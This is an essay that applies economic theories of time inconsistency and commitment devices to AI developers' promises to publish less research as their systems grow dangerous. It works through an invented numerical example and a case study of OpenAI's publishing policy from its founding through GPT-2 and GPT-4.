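# Time inconsistency in AI developers' promises to stop publishing as capabilities grow

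## The plan to publish now and stop later

AI developers have long published much of their research, including papers on how their systems work, the code for their experiments, and the results of safety tests. Some have also said they will publish less once their systems become dangerous, as OpenAI did in its 2018 Charter. Such a developer benefits from openness immediately, for instance in hiring, because researchers like to publish. It has to keep its promise years later, when its rivals, its finances and perhaps its managers have changed. It is unclear whether outsiders can believe the promise before then.

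Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best for its maker at the time of the announcement but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a man planning a Saturday party tells his neighbours on Monday that the music will stop at midnight. This is his best plan on Monday, because without it they would complain to the landlord. By midnight on Saturday, he has already had the benefit of their consent, the party is going well, and he would rather play on. His promise is credible if the neighbours have reason to expect that he will still want to keep it at midnight, perhaps because he starts work at six and will be glad to go to bed. Otherwise, he can use a commitment device, which is an arrangement made in advance that penalises breaking a promise or makes it impossible. For example, he can hire the loudspeakers from a firm that collects them at midnight, so that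 the music stops even if he wants it to continue.

A developer that promises to stop publishing is in the same position as the host, except that it may not have said when it will stop. A promise's trigger is the capability or event at which the developer must act. Without a trigger, it is hard for an outsider to show that the developer has broken the promise.

### What a developer can publish

Publishing here means making research results, methods or code public. How much this helps others build the same system depends on what the developer publishes. A new idea, such as a neural network design, saves rivals from having to find it themselves. A training method saves them failed attempts, and code saves them the work of turning a description into a working program. Safety findings, such as a test for a dangerous ability or an account of how a safeguard failed, often do not help anyone build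 anything, though some do.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, distinguished technical information, meaning papers, data and code, from strategic information such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. She thought code more dangerous to share than papers, because someone working from a paper still has to find the right settings and cope with different hardware to reproduce the result. (This protection weakens as programming gets easier.) She also suggested that a developer could publish the code that specifies what a system optimises for and withhold the code that does the optimising.

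Publishing research about a model and releasing its weights are separate acts, and a developer can do either without the other. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Training is very expensive, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*, and anyone who downloads the weights can adapt the finished model without paying for it. In 2019 OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 in a paper but held back the full model, citing the risk of malicious use. Meta does roughly the reverse with its Llama models, letting anyone download the weights but keeping the training code and data to itself. People often call such models "open source", but *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for systems that come with everything needed to reproduce them, including training data.

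The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes that model weights cannot be recalled once they are released. The same is true of a paper that thousands of people have read. Closing, which means ceasing to publish some or all of the research that a developer would earlier have published, therefore affects only later work. Its value depends on how quickly older results become outdated.

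### Start open, close later

The argument for starting open and closing later goes back to *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2016 technical report by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A journal version followed in 2017 with the relevant passages almost unchanged. Bostrom asked how openness affects two problems. The control problem is how to get a very advanced AI to do what its designers intend. The political problem, as he called it, is how to get the people who hold such an AI to use it for the common good. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing freely about algorithms and insights, as soon as practicable.

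1. If very advanced AI is still reasonably far off, whatever a developer publishes now would have spread anyway by the time the final stage arrives.
2. Early publishing therefore does little to tighten the final race, and it brings real gains in the meantime, since more people can use new techniques at low cost.
3. Late publishing is different. When everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the developers, and more of them stand close behind the leader.
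4. A leader with rivals close behind cannot pause without giving up its lead.
5. So a project might start open and switch to a closed policy "at the appropriate time".

The fourth step matters most. Bostrom imagined that making an AI controllable takes six months after the rest of the system is finished. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful team, and if enough teams are nearly as advanced, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards. Safety measures that reduce performance create the same problem, because a team whose safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one needs a long lead to be able to use it. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander tells this as a story about a Dr. Good, who works out the principles of AI and holds off building it until she has tested enough, but puts her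 results on the internet, where Dr. Amoral downloads them and then switches his machine on.

In slides from early 2017, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom guessed that the leader would be a couple of years ahead of the nearest follower if developers share little, a few months ahead if they share a lot, and not ahead at all in the limit of full sharing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* now allows a rough check. It put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on prominent benchmarks. The leader's nearest follower can't be further behind than that, so by this measure six months of control work would use up more than half of the lead. However, the benchmarks cover only released models, and a developer may have a better one it hasn't released.

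The first step makes sense only while advanced AI is far off, and at some point that will stop being true without anybody announcing it. A developer that adopted the policy in 2016 would have to keep asking whether advanced AI was still far off while it enjoyed the benefits of publishing. Bostrom also did not say what should trigger the stop. He left "the appropriate time" to the developer's judgement, which time inconsistency makes unreliable.

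### Difficulties with the plan

Bostrom himself raised the most damaging objection. One of the main reasons for wanting openness is the hope that it will stop a small group from monopolising the benefits of advanced AI. He concluded that reversible openness is not a credible commitment to share, so a developer that keeps the option of closing takes that hope away.

The problem is worse for a developer that promises both to stop publishing when the work becomes dangerous and to share the benefits with everybody. As long as it shares by publishing, anything that strengthens one promise weakens the other. Continuous publishing is very good evidence that the developer is willing to share, since nobody can take back what others have already read. But to keep its promise to stop, the developer must retain the power to stop, and outsiders who see that power have to allow for the possibility that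 it will be used for profit. If the developer gave up that power, for example through a contract obliging it to publish everything, its promise to share would become believable, but it could no longer keep its promise to stop.

The proposed solution is to share something other than the science. The slides recommend "openness for now", then an ability to withhold science and algorithms until sharing is safe, together with a credible commitment to share benefits and influence. They don't explain what would make that commitment credible. Bostrom's paper is a little more concrete. It lists cross-holdings of stock, under which each developer gains when a rival succeeds, as well as joint research ventures and pledges of collaboration. These could work even if developers published nothing, but outsiders who once received the papers themselves would then depend on the developer's future conduct.

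The switch may also never happen. Bostrom wrote that near-term openness could lock in if a cultural norm takes root or if developers make commitments they cannot easily back out of. He saw an advantage in this as well as a danger, because rivals who expect a full share of the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. But for a developer that plans to stop publishing later, lock-in is an obstacle. In a bachelor's thesis, *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, Reddel (2020) modelled the process as a series of steps in which present openness shapes later openness, and found a single lock-in at the most open extreme. Because the model includes a bias towards openness, this result is better read as a careful statement of the worry than as evidence for it.

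The limited evidence is mixed. AI researchers had norms of openness strong enough to make the first refusals to publish controversial. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) describes a community divided over OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. But these norms have not kept the largest developers open. In June 2026, The Information (2026) referred in passing to a move by the leading AI companies to publish less of their research.

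In a note to the argument, Bostrom added a consideration that would reverse the order. If going from closed to open is easier than going from open to closed, a developer that starts open gives up a valuable option, because it could have started closed and opened up later. Opening is clearly easier for any single result, since a developer can publish a withheld paper later but can't withdraw a published one. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends keeping some very capable models closed at least at first, and possibly opening them once safety mechanisms and society's defences have improved. That advice concerns whole models, including their weights, where a mistake does more harm than with most papers. It is less clear that opening is easier for a publishing policy, because that depends on how staff, investors and rivals respond when the policy changes. Starting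 closed also has a credibility problem, because the promise to open up later can be time-inconsistent too.

### Three ways the promise can fail

A developer can stop publishing too late, after its results have become dangerous, and no later change of policy can make those results secret again. This can happen without any single reckless decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that each release of an open-weight model may add an acceptable amount of risk while the total grows large, and the same can be true of a series of papers. The developer can truthfully say of each paper that most of it is already known.

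A developer can also stop publishing early for its own advantage and give safety as the reason. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which raised the question of delaying or withholding some findings for security reasons, noted that developers who withheld results at that time usually did so to protect intellectual property. A promise to close for safety gives developers a respectable way to act on this existing commercial motive. Society then loses the benefits of early openness without becoming safer. Outsiders will struggle to detect this, because the developer publishes less whether its motive is safety or commercial advantage, and Krakovna pointed out how hard it is to verify what technical information a company is sharing at all. A fall in the number of papers, such as the one The Information mentions, isn't enough to establish whether developers are keeping a promise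 or exploiting it.

One partial remedy is for developers to explain their decisions even when they withhold their research. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) proposes that developers explain their choices about publication and release, so that those choices can affect their reputations. The explanations would have to be specific to be of much use. Requiring a developer to justify every decision to withhold research would deter it from withholding for profit, but it would also slow the developer down when it has good reasons to withhold, making it more likely to stop publishing too late.

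The remaining failure is that a developer closes at the right time but also withholds the safety research it promised to keep sharing. Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. In its Charter, OpenAI likewise expects sharing safety research to become more important as other publishing declines. The evidence that developers break this promise is limited. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that leading developers keep some safety research internal, based on several unnamed accounts. The post presents this claim with confidence, but its explanations with much less. The possible commercial reasons it discusses include a reputation as the only safe supplier, the greater usefulness of safer models, and a head start when regulation tightens.

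An innocent explanation also came up in the discussion of the post. Much safety research at these companies concerns scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check, and these methods also make the systems more capable. Publishing them might speed up the race that closing was supposed to slow. Bostrom's proviso about spill-over may therefore cover a good part of the safety research that a developer could share, and the developer decides how much it covers.

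## Why a sincere promise can fail when the time comes

A developer can sincerely promise to stop publishing and still prefer to continue once its systems become dangerous. In the decades after 1950, economists found more than one cause of this kind of reversal, mostly by studying household saving, bargaining and government policy. A remedy for one cause may not work for another.

### The rewards come before the sacrifice

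*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the best-known account. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure it would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are standing, the government will find flood protection worth the cost, so they build the houses and the government then builds the dams.

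Their other simple example is patents. Before an invention exists, a government has good reason to promise inventors a monopoly, because the prospect of profit encourages them to do the work. Once the invention exists, the monopoly only makes the product more expensive, so the efficient policy is to refuse the patent. A government that always chose the best policy for the current situation would refuse every time, and inventors would learn not to count on patents. Nobody seriously recommends refusing all patents. The government sensibly has to decide in advance how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against the cost to consumers.

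The general argument can be made with just two periods. What people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second. A government planning in the first period therefore considers both how the expected policy will affect what people do now and what the policy will do once it is in force. By the second period people have already acted, so the government considers only the policy's effects from then on. It will usually choose a different policy, unless people's expectations never affected what they did or their early decisions did not matter.

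A promise can fail without bad motives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), a background paper for the economists' shared Nobel prize, stresses that the problem arises even when a government wants exactly what its citizens want and nothing unforeseen happens. It can also arise when the government considers the whole future, so short-sightedness is not the cause.

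A promise to stop publishing can benefit a developer long before it has to be kept. It can attract staff who want a careful employer, donations from people who worry about AI, and patience from regulators who might otherwise have written rules. By the time the developer has to stop, the staff have joined, the donors have donated and the regulators have waited several years. Stopping can't earn these benefits again, so a developer that looks only at the consequences from that day on will leave them out of its decision. Staff can still resign and regulators can still lose patience, so the developer has a reason to keep its word if it still needs their support, but it may need less support than it did at the start.

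Unlike the government in these examples, a developer also has commercial interests, but the problem would exist even without them. A developer that sincerely believes the world will be safer if it leads the field may decide, when the time comes to stop publishing, that publishing one more paper to keep its best researchers does more good than honouring its promise.

### Preferences that change as the date approaches

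Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had described a different cause some twenty years earlier. He imagined a person who plans his spending over the coming years and gives less weight to pleasures that are further away. As those pleasures get closer, their relative weights can shift, so he may want to revise the plan even if nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz showed that the person will stick to the plan only if he discounts the future at a constant rate, so that each extra year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. He then weighs 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1956 as he does in 1957. Strotz doubted that people are born discounting at a constant rate. Most give extra weight to the immediate present, which is why they resolve to start saving next month rather than now.

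Strotz allowed that the decision-maker could be a firm. Suppose a developer's managers give full weight to the current year and half weight to every later year. Stopping publication at the trigger will cost the company 10 that year and bring it 15 the following year, perhaps through lighter regulation. Several years beforehand, the managers halve both figures, compare a cost of 5 with a benefit of 7.5, and sincerely plan to stop. When the year arrives, the cost counts in full at 10 but the benefit is still halved to 7.5, so they publish.

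The managers may also be different people by then. Strotz compared a person at successive dates to brothers who take control of an estate's income in turn, each with his own favourites. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which studies how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, calls the corresponding problem "type shift". The people in charge can change, and so can the aims of those who stay, particularly as great power comes within reach. A signal that would be convincing if aims were fixed can therefore fail. The founders of an AI company face the same difficulty when they make a promise that later managers will have to keep.

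Someone who foresees his own change of mind has two options, according to Strotz. He can precommit, by removing the tempting choice or arranging a penalty for his later self. (Strotz himself took his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although this meant giving up some interest.) Or he can reject every plan he knows he will not follow and choose the best of the rest, which Strotz called consistent planning. For a developer that expects to break its promise, the best remaining plan may be not to publish in the first place, which is a further argument for starting closed.

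### How a promise becomes binding

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how giving up freedom can change what other people believe. A buyer who is willing to pay $20,000 for a house wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little. If he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the seller can see that paying more is no longer worth it to him.

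The seller can undermine the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it. This is renegotiation, in which those who can enforce a commitment agree to change or drop it. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much.

Sincerity alone does not make a promise binding. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal rights, and Schelling explained that this right gives a corporation the power to make a promise. People will not lend to a company or sign contracts with it if they have no remedy against it. He also described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner willing to swear not to inform on him, both searching desperately for a way to make the oath binding. A developer that promises to stop publishing is in a similar position to the prisoner if nobody can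 sue, overrule or otherwise penalise it for continuing.

A commitment must also be clear enough for others to notice a breach. Schelling warned that when the limits are vague, both sides may find it convenient at the critical moment to decide that nobody has crossed them. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, declared that it would give more to countries with especially sound policies and less to others. It had not settled the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or lowered them, and few found the declaration convincing. A promise to publish "less" has the same defect when nobody knows how much the developer would otherwise have published.

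To make a promise clear, people may have to tie it to something other than their real concern. Schelling's example was a penalty for carrying weapons rather than for using them. A developer might tie its promise to the computing power used in training or to a score on a named test, although neither is the danger itself.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the penalty for breaking a promise might need to be. A developer's systems have capability c, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 each year. In each year that the developer publishes, outsiders gain 4 from the research and suffer a harm equal to c. Outsiders therefore want the developer to publish while c is below 4 and stop when c reaches 4, and the developer promises to do so.

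The developer itself gains 6 a year from publishing, for instance through easier hiring. But its papers also help its rivals, so it loses kc a year, where k measures how much a given level of published capability hurts it commercially. Left alone, the developer publishes until c reaches 6/k, then stops because any further rise in c would make its losses exceed its gains.

| k | Developer closes at | Compared with the promise |
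|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | c = 12 | Eight years late |
| 1.5 | c = 4 | On time |
| 3 | c = 2 | Two years early |

The promise is self-enforcing only with k = 1.5, meaning that the developer wants to keep it when it falls due even without an outside penalty. This is a coincidence of the numbers, because a developer's losses to rivals need not grow in step with the harm to everyone else. With k = 3, the developer stops publishing for commercial reasons while outsiders still want its research.

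When k = 0.5, the developer would gain 6 − 2 = 4 at the trigger by publishing for another year, so it will stop only if outsiders impose a penalty of at least 4. The required penalty is 6 − 0.5c, which falls to 2 at c = 8 and to zero at c = 12 because the losses to rivals keep growing. The developer therefore needs the most pressure when the promise falls due, but outsiders then have little reason to be angry, because the harm to them has only just caught up with the benefit. If they can impose a penalty of only 2, the developer will not stop publishing until c = 8, when each year of publishing does them a net harm of 4.

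The same numbers show why such a developer might promise sincerely. If it closes at c = 4, it gives up 4 that year, 3.5 the next, and 18 in total before it would have closed anyway. Suppose that early support from staff, donors and regulators is worth 20 to the developer, and that they will give it only if they have reason to expect the promise to hold. At the start, the developer is better off by 2 if it makes a promise it is sure to keep than if it makes none. At c = 4 it already has the 20, and closing would only lose it 18. Supporters who foresee this will withhold their support, so a developer that cannot bind itself is worse off too.

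Outsiders lose much more if they wrongly believe the promise. Publishing brings them a net gain of 10 before c reaches 4 and a net loss of 28 as c rises from 4 to 12, so they would have been better off if the developer had never published. These totals depend on the assumption that harm grows steadily, but they show that the gains from early openness may be smaller than the losses from a failure to stop.

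### What reputation can do

A developer that breaks its promise will lose trust, which may be enough to deter it. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because each side expects future dealings to be worth more than the gain from cheating once. In the example, suppose that publishing at the trigger brings a single gain of 4, but the lost trust lowers the developer's payoff by 1 in every later year. If the developer's discount factor (the weight it gives to next year relative to this year) is d, these losses are equivalent to losing d/(1 − d) today. That is at least 4 only if d is at least 0.8.

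Assuming that a developer gains only once from breaking its promise makes the promise look easier to keep, because a developer that has already lost people's trust may as well keep publishing. If it would continue until c = 12, the loss of reputation deters it from breaking the promise only if its discount factor is at least about 0.94.

A race between developers makes the promise harder to keep. Losing trust hurts a developer only while it still needs the people whose trust it lost. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that the race ends, either because the developer has won and no longer needs them or because it has lost and has no business left to protect. Even a perfectly patient developer then has a discount factor of only 0.7. The later losses are worth about 2.3 today, which is less than the gain of 4, so the developer publishes. Concern for its reputation won't stop it whenever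 the yearly chance of the race ending is above 20%. That is most likely late in the race, when the research is probably also most dangerous.

Reputation might still support a weaker promise. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found that a central bank's reputation can partly replace a formal rule. In their model, inflation falls between the rate under an ideal rule and the rate under full discretion, and is closer to the discretionary rate when the bank discounts the future heavily. A developer with a discount factor of 0.7 could credibly promise to close at about c = 7.3, because another year of publishing at that point would gain it less than 2.3. That is much better than closing at 12, but still above the 4 that outsiders wanted.

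Schelling also proposed dividing one large promise into many small ones. If two people each offer to give the Red Cross a million dollars on condition that the other does the same, they can pay in small instalments, so that neither risks much on the other's honesty. A developer could likewise withhold its code at one level of capability, its training methods at the next and its remaining papers after that, so outsiders would learn early whether it keeps its word.

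Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive actor can feign restraint until it has gained decisive power and then do as it likes. Penalties that look large today may be trivial to it by then. They call this "power shift". They are writing about states, and they doubt whether AI will ever give anyone such an advantage. They think breaking a promise would still do a dominant state some harm, but probably not enough to make the promise credible without other measures. A company seems likely to remain more exposed to penalties than a state, because it is still subject to courts and a government.

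### Punishment comes after the harm

A central bank that breaks a promise to keep inflation low can still bring inflation down later and give the public most of what it wanted. Fines and lost trust can deter a developer from publishing a dangerous method, but they cannot undo the publication once it has happened.

A threat to punish a developer for publishing can also be time-inconsistent, and therefore less believable, because carrying it out hurts the punishers too once the paper is out. Staff would have to give up their jobs, and donors who withdraw may damage safety work they care about. Schelling observed that when a threat has failed to deter, it no longer serves a purpose and both sides would be glad to find a way out of it. Punishment may also protect less by then, since the next paper does little extra harm if the most dangerous method is already public.

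Some punishers have more reason than others to follow through. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen, because it has a reputation to maintain for later accidents. A regulator that deals with many developers has the same incentive, unlike a donor who supports only one.

When nobody can take research back after it is published, a commitment device that works before publication is safer than a penalty afterwards. For example, the developer could be required to get consent from someone stricter than its own managers.

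### The case for keeping a free hand

A developer has to choose the trigger for ending publication years ahead, before anyone can say which results will be dangerous. If the trigger is too low, as it may have been when OpenAI held back GPT-2, the world loses work that would have done more good than harm. If it is too high, the developer can publish dangerous research without breaking its promise. Strotz thought that such uncertainty explains why people do not bind themselves more often, since they also value keeping their options open.

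AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues more broadly against precautionary limits, on the grounds that the evidence for catastrophic risk is thin, legal thresholds are arbitrary, and keeping the best models closed leaves everybody dependent on a few companies. Because the commentary concerns open weights, only part of this argument applies to publishing. A business that wants to adapt a model and run it privately needs the weights, and a paper is no substitute. But outside researchers do need published methods to check a developer's claims and build on its work, so closing too early does harm. The commentary also accepts that open models may be impossible to withdraw. This undermines its advice to delay restrictions until the evidence is strong, because for some results that evidence will come only after publication.

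Economists have had this argument about central banks. Kydland and Prescott showed in 1977 that a policymaker with discretion can adopt the right policy on the day but cannot make people count on it beforehand. Until then, Stanley Fischer recalled in 1988, discretion had seemed clearly better than rules, because a policymaker with discretion could always do whatever a good rule would have prescribed. In light of the 1977 result, Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, treated discretion as a kind of rule that guarantees nothing about the government's future behaviour.

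A binding rule can still leave some discretion. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) modelled a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public does not, but is also tempted to create surprise inflation. In their model, the best arrangement is for the law to set a maximum inflation rate and leave the bank free below it. The maximum should be tighter when the temptation is strong relative to the importance of the bank's private knowledge, and in severe cases the bank should have no discretion.

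For a developer, the equivalent would be a ceiling on the capability at which it may publish. It could use its own knowledge to stop earlier, but it could not publish past the ceiling. In the worked example, even a badly placed ceiling is better than none when k = 0.5. Without one, outsiders lose 28 from late publishing. A ceiling at c = 8, which is far too high, reduces this loss to 6. With a ceiling at c = 2, which is too low, they lose only 3, in forgone research. When k = 1.5, however, the developer would have stopped at the right time anyway, so a ceiling at c = 2 only does harm. When k = 3, no ceiling helps, because the developer stops too soon. The case for binding a developer therefore depends on how far its interests will have diverged from everyone else's by the time the promise falls due.

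One weakness in the comparison with central banks is that anyone can look up the inflation rate, while outsiders can rarely tell how dangerous an unpublished result is. A ceiling has to refer to something outsiders can measure, and if the measure is crude, a strict ceiling will often stop the wrong research.

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departs from them, and that change slowly except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. A developer could adopt a similar delay for changes to the trigger at which it has promised to stop publishing. It could then correct a trigger it had set without knowing enough, but it could not move the trigger on the day it reached it. The delay would have to be longer than the developer can see ahead, because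 a company that knows a year in advance that it will reach the trigger can announce the change in time. In a field that moves as fast as AI, a delay that long could also leave a mistaken trigger in force for much of the period in which it matters. An exception for emergencies would help with such mistakes, but a developer under pressure could easily describe a rival's progress as an emergency.

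## What OpenAI promised about publishing and what it did

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a developer that first published freely and later withheld much of its research. It publicly described its publishing policy several times, and a later lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, revealed many of the founders' private emails. Outsiders can therefore compare what OpenAI announced with what its founders expected and what the company did.

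### The founders expected to close

When OpenAI was founded as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). Its founding statement did not mention any circumstances in which it would stop.

Three weeks before the launch, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had emailed Musk a plan for governing the laboratory. OpenAI (2024) released the email in response to the lawsuit. Under the plan, the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The rule would have been a real commitment device, because it applied before publication and named who would decide. Its weakness was that Altman, Musk and the research director,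 Ilya Sutskever, would sit on the board and choose its two outside members. Musk objected to the corporate structure but did not comment on the rule, which appears in neither the founding statement nor the 2018 Charter.

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, warned Musk by email that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe, and linked to Scott Alexander's essay about Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever restated the essay's argument that if AI improves very quickly once it works, and a safe version is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He agreed that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed,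 and that it was fine not to share the science. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange, including Musk's reply of "Yup", from the court documents.

This is very close to the plan that Bostrom set out the same year, though Sutskever gave a franker reason for the open phase. He wanted OpenAI to close later for safety, but to stay open in the meantime because it helped with hiring. Musk had seen the launch the same way. In a December 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

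In a post about the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email as evidence that Musk knew the mission did not require open-sourcing very advanced AI. The email supports this, because Musk plainly agreed that the laboratory would share less. But the quotation in the body of the post stops just before the words about recruitment, which matter most to anyone who joined OpenAI because it published.

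The founders acknowledged that openness might be temporary. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for a fact-checker at the magazine *Wired*, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that this seemed best for now, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI would still give away all the benefits, he said. A careful reader of such answers could have expected OpenAI to withhold some research eventually, but only for safety reasons.

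### From a promise to a forecast

OpenAI made its strongest promise about publishing, which few people remember, on an early version of its *Mission* page: "We will not keep information private for private benefit". OpenAI also said there that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. The page is undated, but it gives the staff as 60, and an email from Sutskever puts the headcount at 55 in July 2017. Outsiders would have found it hard to prove a breach because they could not see OpenAI's motives, but the promise covered the case in which a developer withholds information for its own advantage and cites safety.

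OpenAI dropped this sentence when it wrote its Charter in 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to providing "public goods", which it says "today" include most of its AI research. It expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing safety, policy and standards research will become more important.

The Charter's other pledge about the future shows that OpenAI could be more definite. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start helping it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

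| | Publishing less | Stopping to assist a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "expect" | "commit" |
| Trigger | None | Typically, a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years |
| Who decides | Not stated | Not stated; OpenAI would agree details case by case |
| Penalty | None | None |

Even the pledge to assist leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve help. The sentence on publishing binds it much less, because it is only a forecast. If OpenAI published dangerous research for years, or stopped publishing the next day, the forecast would be wrong but no promise would be broken. Outsiders can use only the stated reason as a test, because OpenAI mentioned safety and security and did not mention competition.

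In the half about safety research, OpenAI predicted that sharing this research would become more important, but did not promise to share more of it. The prediction could turn out to be true even if the company shared nothing.

By then OpenAI was less attached to academic publishing than its founding statement suggests. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk in an email, "We don't encourage paper writing", to explain why OpenAI should not judge itself by how many papers a conference accepted. Laboratories can also publish through blog posts and code. In the same email, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI had to be perceived as providing a public good to researchers and as keeping other developers "honest and open" by its example.

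### GPT-2: a cautious start

OpenAI acted on its forecast within a year. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could convincingly continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. It published a paper and the smallest of the model's four versions, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It quoted the Charter's sentence on publishing less, called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

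OpenAI then released the model in stages, starting with the smallest version, which had 124 million weights. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August, while a few universities studied the risks and OpenAI watched for misuse. On 5 November it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights.

OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student, had planned to release his own version but changed his mind after talking to the company. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released theirs that month and estimated that anyone could repeat the training for about $50,000. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not seen them do so.

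Concern about safety is the best explanation for OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. OpenAI had no language product to protect in early 2019, and a company guarding a trade secret would be unlikely to publish the paper and then give the model away nine months later. Critics suspected that OpenAI called the model dangerous to get attention. It did get attention, but it also annoyed many of the researchers it wanted to hire.

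If OpenAI made a mistake, it was to start withholding its work too early. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the concern about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though he credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive systems so that society can get used to each one. The evidence mostly supports him. By November, Gokaslan and Cohen's copy had been freely available for more than two months without visible harm, although that is a short time in which to find propaganda that people would try to hide.

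The delay also cost OpenAI very little, so its caution over GPT-2 is poor evidence about what it would do when caution became expensive.

### GPT-4: competition becomes a reason

For a few years OpenAI continued to describe its main models in detail. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and the mixture of text in its training data. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Meta followed much of the published design when it built OPT-175B, a model of the same size that it offered to researchers in 2022.

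The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 broke with this practice. OpenAI published test scores and examples of what the model could do, but withheld the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the make-up of the training data and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI said it planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing these considerations against the scientific value of openness, but it did not name those parties.

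Sutskever was more direct in an interview with The Verge that week. He said that competition was the more important reason at the time and that he expected safety to become more important later. He pointed out that GPT-4 had taken most of the company a long time to build and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past, because it would make no sense to open-source an extremely powerful AI.

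By OpenAI's own ranking, commercial advantage explains this closure better than safety does. Competition does not appear in the Charter's forecast, and on a natural reading OpenAI was now doing what its *Mission* page had said it would not do. OpenAI can reply that it needs revenue to carry out its mission, so secrecy that protects revenue serves everyone. In its 2024 post about the lawsuit, it said it had realised in 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. But this argument would justify almost any commercial secret, and so leaves the old promise with very little content.

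Critics at the time objected mainly that they could no longer check the model. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI complained that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the training data, so outsiders could not tell where the model was likely to be biased or unreliable. Some also suspected that OpenAI wanted to avoid copyright claims. Safety may still have been one reason, since a description of the training method would have helped careless developers as well as careful ones. OpenAI cited both competition and safety for everything it left out, so outsiders cannot tell what it would have left out for safety alone.

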